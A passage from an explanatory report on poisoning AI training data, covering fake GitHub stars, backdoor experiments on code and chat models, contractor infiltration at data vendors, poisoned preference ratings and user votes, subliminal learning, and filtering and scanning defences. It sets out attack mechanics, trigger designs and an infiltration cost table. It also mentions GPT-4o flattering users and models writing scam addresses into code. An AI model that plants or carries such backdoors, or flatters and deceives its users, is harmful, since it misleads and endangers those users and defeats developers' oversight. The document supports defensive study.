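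In July 2024, sellers charged between $0.10 and $2.00 a star, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. The cheapest order on the researchers' list was 20 stars for $2.40. That would have been enough to meet both the five-star rule for forks in The Stack v3 and the ten-star minimum that *daVinci-LLM* (2026) set for the repositories it crawled. Such thresholds keep out millions of idle uploads, but someone with a few dollars can pass them. Displacing a file from a project with 10,000 stars during deduplication would cost at least $1,000 at the lowest price, and a burst of stars that large is the kind of pattern the researchers' tool detects.

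Stars therefore still affect selection, though not everywhere. Chopra also notes that datatrove, a widely used data-processing library, keeps an arbitrary file from each group of near-copies, regardless of stars. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) keeps repositories in which at least 20% of the code files import another file from the same project. *Seed-Coder* (2025) first cut its raw GitHub data by about 98%, then used a model to score the remaining files on qualities such as clarity and structure. These rules are harder to satisfy with money alone, but a careful attacker can write clear, well-organised code.

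He et al. think that most fake-star campaigns promoted malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, in the hope that people would download it. These campaigns had nothing to do with training data. Few of the repositories the study found can be in The Stack v3, because only 1,783 were still online in January 2025 and Hugging Face compiled its crawl list from records that run to at least May. The study doesn't cover campaigns that began in 2025, so the number of repositories from those campaigns in The Stack v3 is unknown.

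### Experiments on poisoned code models

Researchers have shown that poisoned code can change what a model writes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) summarises two early attacks. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues used poisoned training files to make a code-completion model suggest insecure code in situations the attacker chose. TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2024) hid poisoned material in comments and in docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside their code. It also left the suspicious part of the insecure code out of the training files, so a scanner looking for that part would find nothing.

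Later experiments use more realistic code. *Poison with Style* (2026), which studies triggers based on coding style, uses an open model with 32 billion parameters to write secure and vulnerable programs covering five types of security weakness. Automatic checks removed programs with syntax errors or undefined variables, so the poisoned examples looked like competent work. The researchers also collected real programs from public repositories, removed one function from each and asked the model to fill the gap, to test whether the attack carries over from artificial examples to code that people write.

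An attack can also work without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) examines a method that replaces secure code in a training set with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the plain-language description beside it unchanged or nearly unchanged. The researchers tested existing detection methods against this attack and concluded that it exploits a weakness current defences do not address.

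Testing the finished model may be easier. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no access to a model's parameters or training data. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned models on clean code mixed with poisoned examples from CodeBreaker, an earlier attack. For each vulnerability, they wrote 20 ordinary requests that would lead a clean model to produce secure code. A scanner organised by type of vulnerability can find only the types its designers include.

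Removing the behaviour afterwards is also difficult. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports one experiment on code models in which the largest were the most susceptible and common defences could not undo the damage. In all of this work, researchers controlled the training data, and several attacks took place in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The agent backdoor described earlier is better evidence that harmful commands can persist after pretraining, but its poisoned documents did not come from a repository.

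### What models have already learned

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token. The code it wrote sent his wallet's private key to a web address run by scammers. Within 30 minutes of running it, he had lost about $2,500. Chen and colleagues report that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

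To measure how often language models put malicious web addresses in code, Chen and colleagues collected 28,570 pages from known scam sites and used language models to turn them into more than 265,000 programming requests. Four models released in 2024 then wrote the code, and three security services checked the web addresses in it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged as malicious. The rate in everyday programming is almost certainly much lower, because every request was based on a page from a scam site.

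The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had drawn malicious code from all four models, and tested them on seven models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave malicious addresses least often, in response to 12.9% of requests, partly because its filters blocked 40% of the requests. DeepSeek's model gave them most often, at 47.3%. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site, which could have led the models to include its address. But the models also gave malicious addresses for the other 1,035 requests, at rates from 13.8% to 48.8%. All seven models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

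Chen and colleagues conclude that scams have contaminated training data on a large scale. This is the most likely explanation, since their audit excluded addresses that a model finds through search, but they did not look for the addresses in any training set. A model might instead invent a plausible address that a criminal had already registered, or learn a genuine one that later changed owners.

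The criminals clearly meant to deceive programmers, but the audit gives no evidence that they were also aiming at training data. The researchers say that spreading the documentation widely made AI systems more likely to find it. The harm to the user is the same whether or not the criminals intended to poison training data, but a defender who looks only for deliberate poisoning would miss ordinary fraud that crawlers happen to collect.

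A model that recommends insecure code may simply have learned from honest mistakes, which are common in public repositories. *Cracks in The Stack*, a 2025 paper, traced almost 600 million code samples from The Stack v2 through the later history of open-source projects. It found newer versions of 17% of them, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. The paper also gives a figure of 2.36% for fixes to publicly catalogued security flaws. If that is a share of the newer versions, the dataset contains about 2.4 million samples with a known flaw that someone has since fixed. If it is a share of only the bug fixes, the number is about 400,000.

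### Controls and what they miss

Malware scanning is the most direct control. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned source files, pull requests, notebooks and issues with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and removed 59,442 files out of 654 million, or about one in 11,000. They did not scan the documentation. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that an earlier scan of the first version of The Stack flagged only 654 files. Antivirus programs mainly recognise malware already catalogued. They miss new malware and are not designed to find code that is merely insecure or instructions that direct a programmer to a fraudulent service. Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the steps for version 3 and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

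Provenance, a record of where each file came from, helps after a problem is discovered. The Stack v3 stores the repository and commit for every file, so a developer who learns that a project was compromised can exclude all its files from the next training run. The record can't show whether an author is honest, and it looks normal for a malicious change that a trusted project has accepted.

Developers can also run code in an isolated environment and discard whatever fails its tests. This would catch many of the random errors that protesters plant, but not insecure code that works, which most of the poisoning experiments use, or harmful behaviour that the tests never trigger. Many repository files cannot run on their own, and documentation cannot run at all.

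Rules about account age would stop the crudest campaigns. He and colleagues found that 32% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns were active for a single day. The rest stayed active about as long as ordinary users, so an age rule would let many of them through, along with older accounts that have changed hands. The age of a repository can mislead too. One repository in their study looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware.

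Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in the code a model writes against lists of known scams before the user sees the code. Developers could apply the same check to training data. General safety filters are a poor substitute, since OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the malicious programs from the seven models and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. The lists also have gaps. The audit found 62 scam domains that were missing from a major list until the researchers reported them, although the training data of the models that produced these domains ended before August 2024.

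## Fine-tuning data from contractors, public datasets and users

A file planted in a code repository ends up among a vast number of other documents, but post-training sets are much smaller. The fine-tuning sets that Souly and colleagues poisoned had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, so one example was at least a hundred-thousandth of the data, whereas one document is about a three-billionth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Commercial developers' fine-tuning sets are probably larger than these but still tiny compared with a web crawl.

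Each post-training example also tends to have more influence than a web page, which teaches a model to predict text in general. The example shows the model how to answer a particular kind of request, which is usually what an attacker wants to change. Because post-training comes last, there is also less clean training afterwards that could weaken a planted behaviour.

Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to reach than web data. Developers buy much of it under contract and keep it private, so nobody can add to that part by publishing a web page. An outsider has to get hired as a contractor, persuade a developer to adopt a public dataset, or use a chatbot and hope that its developer trains on the conversation.

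### How developers commission the work

The best-known vendors of post-training data are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. They recruit people online, give them tasks and deliver the results to AI developers. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages about $133 each.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows a copywriter who uses the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV, and a few weeks later Mercor offered her work. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing questions a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Her managers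 referred to the developer only as "the client".

Developers want these lists, often called rubrics, for reinforcement learning. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't check the quality of advertising copy or financial analysis in the same way. A grader, often another model, can use one rubric to score thousands of attempts at the same task, so a mistake in a rubric can affect far more training than a mistake in one answer.

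Mercor cancelled Katya's project within days and then had her score existing conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. In the first job she could have poisoned the data by putting a trigger in the questions she chose and the answers she wrote, but in the second she could only give dishonest scores to conversations that somebody else had supplied.

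Pay varies widely. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's report that people rating Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour, or $21 for more specialised raters. The recruiter's post that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting from $45 an hour. Outsource Accelerator reports Mercor rates of $150 for poets and $250 for dermatologists. Mercor's chief executive says the company's average is $95, but Business Insider also spoke to workers there who complained about a project that paid $16.

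Expert work is hard to review because the reviewer may know less than the writer. Suppose the beekeeper, now retired, takes a job writing questions and answers about hives and recommends a useless treatment for mites. A reviewer who checks the grammar, the format and the rubric will probably approve it. Only another beekeeper is likely to notice, and paying a second expert could double the cost of the example.

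### Spam, borrowed accounts and machine-written answers

Vendors have struggled to control the quality of this work. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises internal Scale AI documents that Inc. magazine obtained about a project for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and ChatGPT text. Many still got paid, and some returned after the company removed them. A former manager said nobody checked whether workers had the degrees the client required, and that the company once sent 800 spammers to one team.

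Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before delivering anything to customers. The documents describe what contractors submitted, so they don't show how much spam reached Google. They are better evidence that a stranger could join the project and submit false work than that this work changed a Google model.

Vendors may not know who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in verified accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and on similar services. The main motive is that Outlier pays more in rich countries, so workers elsewhere use accounts in the names of people living in those countries and split the earnings with them. One trader claimed to set up ten false accounts a day.

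The reporters tried to buy an account for $70. The seller asked for another $30, then another $50, and never delivered, so some of this market is a scam. But other people in the groups showed the reporters evidence of work on Canadian and Italian accounts. Outlier said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for fraud. One account manager complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the checks catch many people but did not stop him from opening those accounts.

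A third problem is that some contractors use chatbots to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One said vendors had caught "tons" of people doing this. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

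An internal document tells reviewers on these projects not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and work finished too fast, and they must not tell the contractor which signs they noticed. Supervisors on Scale AI's project for Google had instead been advised to check submissions with a detection program. Human judgement may work better, but a careful cheat could avoid the signs reviewers look for.

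### Breaches at the vendors

Someone who doesn't work for a data vendor can also reach its data by breaking into its systems. In April 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach that began with a compromised copy of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. The breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and at least seven class actions followed, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

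The Next Web (2026) reported that the intruders may also have seen how several AI companies select data and instruct the people who label it. The coverage treats this mainly as a loss of trade secrets, but the instructions could also help a poisoner write work that reviewers accept. OpenAI investigated the breach but did not pause its projects with Mercor.

Scale AI had earlier let anyone with the link read some of its internal documents. Business Insider found 85 of them, with instructions and training data for Google, Meta and xAI. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* adds that anyone with the link could also edit some of them. A false instruction in a manual could change the work of everyone who follows it, so write access to a manual may be more useful to an attacker than a contractor's account.

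There is no public evidence that anyone altered training data or instructions in either case. Both cases show that one intrusion at a vendor can reach data intended for several developers.

### Whether anyone has poisoned this data deliberately

Almost all known misconduct is motivated by money. A contractor who submits gibberish wants to be paid for little work and doesn't care whether the developer uses the text. Such text can make a model worse, but the errors of thousands of unconnected people vary too much to push it toward one particular behavior. A poisoner would submit careful, consistent work that differed from honest work only where the attack required it, so it might show none of the signs that reviewers use to find spam.

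One case of sabotage is public. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing between answers at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

This appears to be the only public admission of its kind, and the contractor was anonymous and did not identify an affected model. The attack was also crude, since it used no trigger, promoted no particular claim, and would be easy to detect. A vendor that gives the same answers to several raters would soon notice one who always disagrees. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate a contractor workforce but that few people have studied how feasible this is. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a successful infiltrator would have no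 reason to talk to a reporter.

### Poisoned ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on dishonest raters. The experiment studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The chatbot is then trained on a set of prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

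Their imagined attacker is a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model should then behave normally without the trigger and reverse its judgement with it:

r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, harmless) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

Here r is the score and p is the prompt. If the chatbot learns from such a reward model, the trigger makes it give harmful answers to any request, even on subjects the attacker never wrote about.

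Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, it scored the harmless answer higher only 44% of the time, down from 75%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even when they poisoned 10%, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison worked no better than choosing at random.

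Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived both reward model training and reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were false. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers and the attacker no longer rates them, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer by chance before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Less poisoned data was enough when training ran longer or the attacker targeted a single subject, such as murder.

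The attack also depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, because otherwise the trigger never appears there. The same person must also write the prompt and judge the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could give the two jobs to different people, which looks like an easy defence.

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO in models of about 7 billion parameters, compared with at least 4% when training with a reward model. They reached 0.5% by poisoning the most influential examples, which a rater who sees only their own tasks would struggle to identify.

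*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) had much less success with DPO, even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The aim was to make two small models volunteer a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. The paper suggests that the cause may lie in what DPO minimises:

loss = −log σ(β[s(chosen) − s(rejected)]), with s(y) = log(π(y) / π₀(y))

In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so a model can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the poisoned one likely enough to ever be written. The models in the experiment learned to prefer the poisoned answers but only sometimes produced such answers.

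In some other experiments, the attacker has more power than a rater has. In *PoisonBench* (2024), the attacker can rewrite the preferred answer to give it an unwanted feature, whereas most raters can only choose between answers that a model has already written. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a choice between two answers affects a model less directly than a numerical reward does. It also cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

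If the 300 contractors on Katya's first project did equal amounts of work, each would supply 0.33% of the data. An attacker would need one or two of them to supply 0.5% of the data, and 15 to supply 5%. The size of the project matters more than the size of the vendor, though a developer may combine data from many projects before training.

### What infiltration would cost

An infiltrator mainly needs time, which the vendor pays for. The table shows the estimated hours of work for three attacks and what a vendor would pay for them at published rates. The estimates assume that an expert example takes three hours to write, and that writing a prompt and comparing two answers takes five minutes. The third row also assumes that the developer has a million comparisons and that 5% of them still have to be poisoned.

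| Attack | Work | Hours | Vendor's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 poisoned examples, the most that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for 80% success (Souly and colleagues) | 3 hours each | 270 | $12,150 at $45 an hour |
| 5% of 42,500 comparisons (Rando and Tramèr) | 5 minutes each | about 177 | about $2,800 at $16 an hour |
| 5% of a million comparisons | 5 minutes each | about 4,200 | about $67,000 at $16 an hour |

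One person working full-time could do the work in the first row in about seven weeks. The work in the third row would take two people a year. An organisation that placed its own staff at a vendor would recover much of their wages, and an attacker who bribed contractors at twice their normal pay would still spend less than a small advertising campaign costs.

These figures don't account for the practical obstacles. An infiltrator has to be assigned to a project that feeds the right model, and Katya's experience shows that a worker may not know which developer a project is for and may lose the project after two days. Reviewers may reject the work, and a strange trigger repeated in 90 examples would stand out if anyone compared them. The attack is cheap enough that price will not deter anyone who has a reason to try, but that doesn't make it likely to succeed.

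### Public datasets and shared tasks

Smaller developers often can't afford vendors, so they fine-tune on datasets that others have published, mostly on Hugging Face. Larger developers use some of these datasets too. An outsider can upload a new dataset to Hugging Face for free, but it will only affect a model if somebody chooses to train on it.

A developer who finds that a stranger's dataset raises a model's score on public benchmarks has an incentive to keep it, but those benchmarks may not detect a backdoor the data introduces. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* studies attackers who exploit developers' wish to score well on such tests. In one of the paper's scenarios, the attacker poisons only the training data and leaves the benchmark unchanged.

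An attacker who took over an established dataset would not need to win anyone's trust. In December 2023 the firm Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 exposed access tokens, strings that work like passwords, for Hugging Face accounts. Hundreds of them let anyone who held them change the owner's files. Hugging Face stores every version of a dataset, but its loading software fetches the latest one unless the user specifies another. Users who request a particular version by its identifier are safe from later changes.

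Errors in a public dataset are hard to correct once it has been copied. UltraFeedback, a popular collection of model answers with scores, exists in several versions edited by different groups. In 2023 the company Argilla found that faulty scores in the original had led one widely used version to mark some bad answers as the better ones. Argilla published a corrected copy, but a developer who already had the old version would not have received the correction automatically. These errors were accidental, but deliberate ones would spread in the same way.

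Developers also exchange reinforcement-learning tasks, each with a problem and a program that checks the answer. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) mixed a small number of poisoned tasks into such a set and planted a backdoor that made models ignore their safety training. Whoever contributes a task may also write its check and so decide what the model gets rewarded for, even though the program can't be bribed as a human rater can.

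*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) examines a related attack in which the grader gives false rewards to the model it is training. The attackers are insiders with direct access to the training process, such as employees or a misaligned model. Most outsiders lack this access, although a contractor who writes rubrics has a limited form of it.

### Users' conversations and votes

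Chatbot users can plant content through their own conversations if they let the company train on them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they turned the setting off, and Google did much the same with its Gemini app. In August 2025, Anthropic had asked its individual users to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already on. The three companies excluded business customers by default.

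Many chatbots also let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed people about this feature in ChatGPT and found that they used it mainly to report how well the system performed, and less often to raise social or ethical concerns. The paper describes the feature as built for individuals, with no way to discuss feedback with others or change it later. Users could still organise elsewhere and vote together.

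In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user steers a model using only prompts and votes. The user writes a prompt that makes the model produce a false statement about half of the time, then votes for the false version. Votes could not reward a false answer the model never gave, and they would teach it little if it always gave one. The researchers trained only small open models, but they confirmed that GPT-5 could be steered into giving the planted answer in about 43% of attempts.

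The main experiments used 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. After training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal or similar entity in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's general ability hardly changed. As in the experiments on pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

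Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented entities or the financial news, the model gave its original answers, even after training on 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was a worrying exception. After only 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its programs, probably because it could already write such code and training only had to make it do so more often.

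The training method also mattered. Most of the runs used an algorithm that learns from separate likes and dislikes. With DPO, the increase on the multiple-choice test was about 11 percentage points, and the false answer appeared in 5% of open replies. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 5% to 65%. The DPO result does show that the effect is not limited to one algorithm.

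Casting 200 votes might take a few hours, but it is unknown how many would reach training. If a developer used one in every thousand rated conversations, an attacker would need to cast 200,000 votes to get 200 into training, and the repeated prompts would be easy to spot. Cox reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read and rate real ChatGPT chats, so a planted conversation may also have to get past a human reviewer before it influences a model.

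There is good evidence that users' votes have affected a commercial model at least once, without any attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Millions of sincere votes produced that change, so we can infer little from it about what a few hundred dishonest votes could do.

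### Text written by other models

Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so content that someone planted in an older model can pass to a newer one. If an older model had learned to favour one brand, the newer model could learn that preference from its text. A backdoor would be less likely to pass on this way, because the older model behaves normally without the trigger. Its text would show the backdoor only if the developer's prompts happened to contain the trigger.

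Outside content can also enter fine-tuning data when contractors paste in answers from a chatbot. The developer believes a person wrote them, so it may not apply the checks it uses for model-written data.

Reviewing the text may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards.

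Harmful traits also spread this way. The team trained a larger model on insecure code, which made it broadly hostile, then had it write numbers and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. When the team trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, it gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while copies trained on numbers from a normal model almost never did. A language model asked to inspect the data could not reliably detect the hidden traits.

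The effect generally occurred only when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it had the same parameters before either was fine-tuned. The researchers' mathematical argument for this is that when two models start out the same, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's output, on any subject, also moves its parameters in the direction the other's have already moved. In models that start with different parameters, the same change need not have the same effect, and the trait usually did not transfer between them.

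This makes subliminal learning a poor tool for most outsiders. They would need to alter a copy of the model that the developer is about to fine-tune, and outsiders cannot get a closed developer's next base model. Developers who build on an open model are more exposed, because an attacker can download the same model, give it a trait and publish harmless-looking data generated by the altered copy. In the experiments, each copy was trained entirely on data from one altered model, so the results do not show how much of a trait would survive if that data were a small part of a normal mix.

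## What filtering and detection remove

Some controls apply to only one route. For example, a hash can show that someone has replaced an image, and a delay before a Wikipedia dump gives editors time to revert bad edits. Whatever route the content took, developers can filter or rewrite text before training, and scan the model or train it further afterwards. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists methods that act during training by selecting reliable examples or limiting the influence of bad ones.

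### What general filters check

The filters in the Olmo 3, FineWeb and DCLM pipelines were designed to select text that trains a capable model efficiently, not to find poison. Blocklists miss new sites and comments on respectable sites, and the rules about length, symbols and repetition check only a page's form.

Quality classifiers come closer to evaluating a page's content. *Olmo 3* trained its classifier on good examples, which were simple explanations from a Reddit forum, conversations with chatbots, and model-written answers to instructions, and on bad examples, which were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A page's score therefore reflects how much it reads like a helpful explanation, so a fluent paragraph on why honey cures hay fever can score well even though the claim is false.

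Graf and colleagues inserted test comments into saved pages. One comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. They also had a language model revise their comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. This did not significantly improve the comments' survival, probably because the filters judge whole pages.

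A high score can even increase a planted claim's influence, since the Olmo 3 team repeated the best pages up to seven times.

Deduplication compares wording rather than meaning. The Olmo 3 pipeline looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words), and FineWeb's settings target documents that are at least 75% alike.

A filter for truth would be much harder to build. It would have to check claims in billions of documents and distinguish pages that assert the honey claim from pages that repeat it to debunk it. Filtering for intent would be harder still, because a mistaken beekeeper and a dishonest honey seller can write the same sentence.

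### Rewriting documents with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed all the filters, split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

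| Planted text | Pages | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition after a trigger | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand beats another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

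Paraphrasing is supposed to keep a text's meaning and correct its wording. It removes random characters because they have no meaning, but about two thirds of the brand claims remain.

Rewriting complements post-training, which in earlier experiments left the gibberish backdoor intact but weakened some planted preferences. If 1.2% of gibberish documents survive rewriting, an attacker would need about 21,000 of them to reach that step for 250 to remain. Rewriting may also weaken the brand claims that survive. Nearly half of them lost their question-and-answer format, and in the largest model the brand preference did not survive fine-tuning without that format.

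Rewriting protects a model only if the developer leaves the original documents out of the training data. Nobody appears to have tested it on the agent backdoor, whose poisoned documents were mostly ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much rewriting damages good text. A paraphrase can introduce errors, and exact wording matters in quotations, laws and program code.

### Why rare poison is hard to find

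Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document to stop their agent backdoor. A filter that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents in their main attack would still leave 5,000, and they found a faint effect with only 2,500. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 planted documents to stop it, or 99% of 10,000.

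False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 250 of the 3.15 billion distinct web documents in the Olmo 3 mix were poisoned, and a detector caught them all but also flagged 0.1% of the good ones. It would flag about 12,600 good documents for every poisoned one, or more than three million in total, far too many for people to read.

Developers might be able to discard all the documents a detector flags without reading them. The Olmo 3 team already left out about two thirds of the web documents that remained after deduplication. But a detector that flags unusual writing would remove a larger share of the text in some dialects, small languages and technical subjects, as FineWeb's formatting rules already do with technical documentation.

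### Trusted sources and agreement between them

Developers can judge the source instead of the text. Hu and colleagues discuss preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Both methods need provenance records like those in The Stack v3 for code. The Olmo 3 team favored certain sources when it started its PDF crawl from academic sites and paper repositories, though it did this to find useful text rather than to avoid poison.

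No one seems to have published a measurement of how much planted text such rules would remove from a pretraining corpus. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, lists ways of verifying provenance at scale as a subject for future research.

A strict rule that allowed only papers, code and encyclopedias would remove most of a corpus like the Olmo 3 mix, where general and mathematical web pages make up about 79% of the tokens. Outsiders could still add content to the remaining sources, since anyone can upload code to GitHub, and the fake studies of bixonimania appeared on a preprint server. Giving unknown sites less weight would lose less text, but it would reduce the influence of honest small publishers, such as the beekeeper, as well as spammers. Source rules also miss false text on trusted sites, whether it comes from a commenter, a contributor or someone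 who has taken over an account.

Developers could also give more weight to claims that several independent sources support. This could catch a falsehood that appears on only one site, but it is hard to tell whether sources are independent. The Pravda sites all copy the same material, and several newspapers repeated Wikipedia's toaster hoax. The *Olmo 3* report cites research in which documents with more copies tended to be of higher quality. But a developer who used the number of copies as evidence of truth would reward whoever published the most copies.

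Checking whether sources agree would also remove true statements that only one source has made, including new discoveries and much local history. It would work worst on obscure subjects, which have few sources. No published study appears to have tested this check as a defence for a pretraining corpus.

### Looking for clusters and tracing bad answers

Poisoned documents made from one template may resemble one another more than they resemble other documents. To look for such groups, a program converts each document into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, then searches for unusual clusters or isolated points. Ordinary text such as weather reports, recipes and legal notices also forms tight clusters, so somebody has to decide which clusters are suspicious.

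*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that word-frequency checks and an AI judge stopped standard poisoning of fine-tuning data, but none of 11 defences, including clustering, reliably stopped a subtler kind. Most of the poisoned datasets contained no clean examples, so the clustering methods had no normal majority to compare against. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether defences would catch a few bad documents in a large clean corpus.

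Searching the training data also has a more basic limit, because a model can learn a response to a particular prompt even though that prompt and response never appear in the data. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) showed this in work that Souly and colleagues summarise.

Tracing starts with a bad answer from the finished model and ranks the training examples by how much each one contributed to the answer. The developer can then inspect the highest-ranked examples and look for others from the same source.

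*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing methods on three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows which documents in a real corpus caused a given behaviour, so the researchers added known bad examples to fine-tuning sets, including harmful answers, backdoors and false facts. They then measured how highly each method ranked these examples.

Even in these tests, the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, because tracing through the full model takes a lot of memory and computation. Tracing a single answer through trillions of pretraining tokens would be far harder. A tracing method also ranks some training example first even when the behaviour has an innocent cause. Tracing can start only after someone has seen the bad answer, so it can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used.

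### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A model scanner checks a model for signs of a backdoor without examining its training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that can be used without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it activates. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Given only the opening of a conversation, such a model often produces fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

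The scanner collects 510 outputs this way and picks out strings that recur in them. It then gives each candidate string x a suspicion score, averaged over several ordinary prompts:

L(x) = average of [γA + δH + ζD]

Here A measures how much attention x receives while the model processes the rest of the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should give a low total because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, produces a nearly fixed response and rarely gives its normal answer. Finally, the scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

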